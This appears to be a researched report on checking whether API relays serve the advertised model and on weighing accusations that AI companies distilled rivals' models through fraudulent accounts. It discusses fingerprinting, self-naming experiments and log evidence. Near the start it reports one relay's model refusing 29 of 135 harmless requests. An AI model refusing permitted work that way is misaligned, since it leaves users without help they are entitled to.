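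The content of the errors can suggest why a relay performs worse than the official service. One relay's Astra matched official accuracy at first but fell almost 25 points behind in the second round. Some of its replies denied that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had been awarded, while others answered the same question correctly. This would be consistent with the relay sending some requests to an older model. Another relay's Opus 5 fell behind because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. Wu and colleagues found no difference when they left out the refusals, so the problem was excessive caution rather than missing knowledge.

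*KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including some that the model consistently gets wrong. In tests with 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 unchanged models.

However, a similar score doesn't prove that a service runs the advertised model. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of GPT-4o-mini on a science test, but 11 points lower on the maths exam. Partial substitution is even harder to detect. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the accuracy test detected the swap only 4% of the time when a quarter of Astra's replies came from its cheaper relative, GPT-6 Luna.

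### From a mismatch to a misleading label

Output text alone seldom proves that a service runs different weights, because settings and software can also change the text. A match to another specific model is better evidence, especially when an independent clue supports it, as token counts did when Parikh identified Gemma 4 behind a Llama label. Even then, the provider may not be at fault. A service that buys access from another company may not know which model that company runs, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration among the possible causes of a substitution.

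Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model but its fingerprint matches another, though they say the mismatch doesn't establish intent. The term is still accurate only if the fingerprint identifies the model correctly, which is doubtful for the GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B. To show that a provider misled its customers, an investigator would also need to know what it promised them. Showing that the provider knew about the substitution would require internal records.

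Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Bruckner found that its one-word answers were as close to those of Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B as two samples from one model typically are. Writer could have built Palmyra X5 on Qwen, but the answers can't show how much Writer changed the model or what it told customers.

### When the developer's service is the only reference

A tester checking an open model can run the published weights and vary the settings to see which differences in the service's answers they explain. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's own service. If a reseller's answers differ from the developer's, the tester has no known copy of the weights on which to check whether a hidden system prompt or a different reasoning setting is the cause.

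The official service can also be faulty. During the 2025 faults at Anthropic, a tester who compared a reseller with Anthropic's own service could have blamed the reseller for differences that Anthropic had caused. Repeated tests can show that an official service has changed, but not whether it was running the advertised model when the tests began.

A developer could sign its replies so that customers could check whether a reseller had altered them. The relays that Wu and colleagues tested offered no such proof. Even with signed replies, customers using a closed model would have to trust the developer about which model it had run.

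## Accusations of distillation between companies

When a developer accuses a rival of distilling its model, the accuser usually holds the evidence, so the public, like customers of a closed model, cannot easily check what it is told.

The disputes are about distilling a competitor's model without permission, not about distillation itself. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and developers often distil their own models to make cheaper ones. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models, and rivals are accused of doing so anyway, often through false accounts.

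### The accusations and the replies

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish that evidence. According to MindStudio's *AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the claim was that DeepSeek had repeatedly queried OpenAI's service and used the replies as training data. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek wrote that it had not intentionally trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

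In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reported that Google complained in the same period of a single campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to Gemini.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's replies. The table lists the accusations that included figures and a named target.

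| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts |
| September 2026 | Three US agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens, millions of exchanges |
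| September 2026 | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot AI | Part of a campaign that reached 15,000 users |

The US government began making similar claims in the spring. ASIS International quotes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that China was using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked them to raise the matter abroad. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, according to TechRadar.

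Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic made its accusation in a letter to US senators. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, had not received an answer from Alibaba when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that Anthropic was trying to hold back competitors.

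In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation to build its new model, Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers interviewed for Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to the lack of evidence.

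The widest accusation came in an advisory that three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published on 8 September 2026. They alleged that six companies had been extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that DeepSeek had used the results to train R1 and V3. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

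In its reply, the ministry defends distillation in general, which Anthropic and the agencies also accept. It doesn't address whether the companies used false accounts or trained on the responses they collected.

### Account and traffic records

Most of the published accusations rest on records that only the accuser can see. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax activity was consistent with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the MiniMax accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

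Such records could be strong evidence of who collected the replies, evidence that comparing two models' answers could not provide. But Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders can't check the attribution. OpenAI gave even less detail about Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI's statement offered no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI said it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply.

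The totals are also hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies often reach American models through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspected distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Evidence that a company used such a network doesn't show that all the traffic was its own, and Anthropic hasn't explained how it separated the suspected distillation from other customers' requests.

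The records also give more direct evidence that replies were collected than that models were trained on them. Anthropic infers the purpose from the requests, which were repetitive, concentrated on a few valuable skills and spread across coordinated accounts. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much the replies contributed to any released model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, which reports that Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, makes the same point about the sector as a whole.

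Dates can rule out some connections. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign designed to extract the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Kimi K3 was already public by then, so the busiest part of the campaign can't have contributed to its original release, though it could have contributed to a later model. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and linked only a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot.

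An accusation of distillation might be true even if the student's answers show little trace of it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers against a set of criteria. A model trained on those grades would learn which answers Claude rates highly, but it wouldn't necessarily write like Claude or repeat Claude's mistakes.

### Models that call themselves Claude

According to ignacyr's blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude 15% of the time, and many people took this as a sign that Moonshot had trained it on Claude's replies. The post doesn't describe how the rate was measured, and a model's answer about who made it can depend on the language and wording of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when a user asks in Chinese.

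An exploratory experiment in 2026 tested whether a teacher's replies can cause this confusion even if they never name the teacher. The researchers took 1,000 everyday questions from a public dataset and collected answers from six commercial and open models. They removed every example that mentioned a model, a company or AI in general, then fine-tuned open models on the rest. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on human-written answers. They then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, repeating every question eight times.

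The table shows results for OLMo-3-32B, an open model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each row gives the share of the model's replies that identified it as a member of the teacher's family.

| Teacher | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% |

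The model had probably already learned from the web to associate Claude's writing style with the name Claude, so once it began to write like Claude, it also called itself Claude. The public text used to train OLMo 3 contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, and the effect was generally stronger in models trained on more recent text.

A further test supports this explanation. The researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English and remove the formatting. In two of the three models they tested, the effect almost disappeared. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rise shrank from 66 percentage points to 28, so the content of the answers may also have contributed.

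The experiment supports the claim that distillation can make a student call itself by its teacher's name, even after the developer has removed every mention of that name. But the name alone is weak evidence of distillation, because OLMo called itself GPT in 45.5% of its replies even after training on human-written answers. A reply of "I'm ChatGPT" was only about 1.5 times as likely after training on GPT-4o's answers as after training on human-written ones.

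For Claude, the same ratio was about 19. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio only compares training on Claude's answers with training on answers written by people. It would be much lower if the innocent alternative were training on public web pages that contain many of Claude's replies. Several replies from one model also aren't separate pieces of evidence, because a single cause can produce them all.

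Self-naming is also a poor guide to which version was the teacher, because the fine-tuned models mostly named older, better-known members of the teacher's family. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on OLMo, and many models that had already been trained to follow instructions changed less than models without that training. A developer can also train a model to give the right name.

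A model trained on another model's answers may adopt its name but little else. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of replies, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five replies to a question on the subject, while Claude gave a neutral answer every time. The researchers ran each set-up only once and didn't test whether the Qwen model made the same factual mistakes as Claude.

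Anyone repeating such a test on a suspect model should avoid resellers, which might really be sending the questions to Claude.

### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Outsiders can also compare what two models write. Ignacyr mentions that people did this with Kimi K3 and found its answers similar to those of other models, but gives no method or figures. The reference-based findings on QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS are more systematic, and other researchers could reproduce them.

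No company seems to have cited shared mistakes in a public accusation so far. Anthropic uses the term "behavioral fingerprinting" for spotting suspicious patterns in requests, not for comparing models' errors. Outsiders could check a comparison of errors, provided the investigator allowed for the high background rates of shared error among public models.

No comparison of outputs can show whether a developer had permission to train on another company's model. Suppose two developers start with identical models and train them in the same way on the same 100,000 replies from Claude, but only one has a licence from Anthropic. The two trained models could have identical weights, in which case every test of their answers would give the same result.

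Shared training data can also make two models alike. Users post chatbot replies on web pages, researchers publish collections of them, and a developer might train on text from a third model that had learned from Claude. The next table lists the evidence that would best help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Licensed distillation | Contracts and records of permitted use |
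| Unlicensed distillation | The accuser's account logs, matched with the student's training data |
| Chatbot replies on the web | A base model that shows the likeness before instruction training, and the web pages it learned from |
| A published collection of replies | Training records that name the collection |
| A third model that learned from the teacher | Records of where the developer got its training text |

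Earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can show when it began to resemble another model. If the base model already did, web text is a more plausible source of the resemblance, though developers sometimes add chatbot replies to a base model's training data too. If the resemblance appeared during instruction training, investigators can focus on the much smaller set of examples used there, but checkpoints can't show how the developer obtained those examples.

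Matching the two companies' records would be far more conclusive. If a model had an 80% chance of choosing each token in a 200-token reply, its chance of producing the same reply again would be less than one in 10¹⁹. Finding thousands of long replies to the suspicious accounts in the accused company's training data would therefore rule out coincidence. The investigator would still need to check that nobody had published those replies.

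If the suspect model's weights are public, an accuser could try a weaker version of this test without seeing the training data. The accuser would collect the replies its own model sent to the suspicious accounts, then generate new ones using the same model version, prompts and settings. If the suspect model had only picked up the general style of the accuser's model, it should predict both sets about equally well. If it predicted the old replies clearly better, it was probably trained on them. An equal result wouldn't clear the accused company, which could have rewritten the replies before training or used them only for grading.
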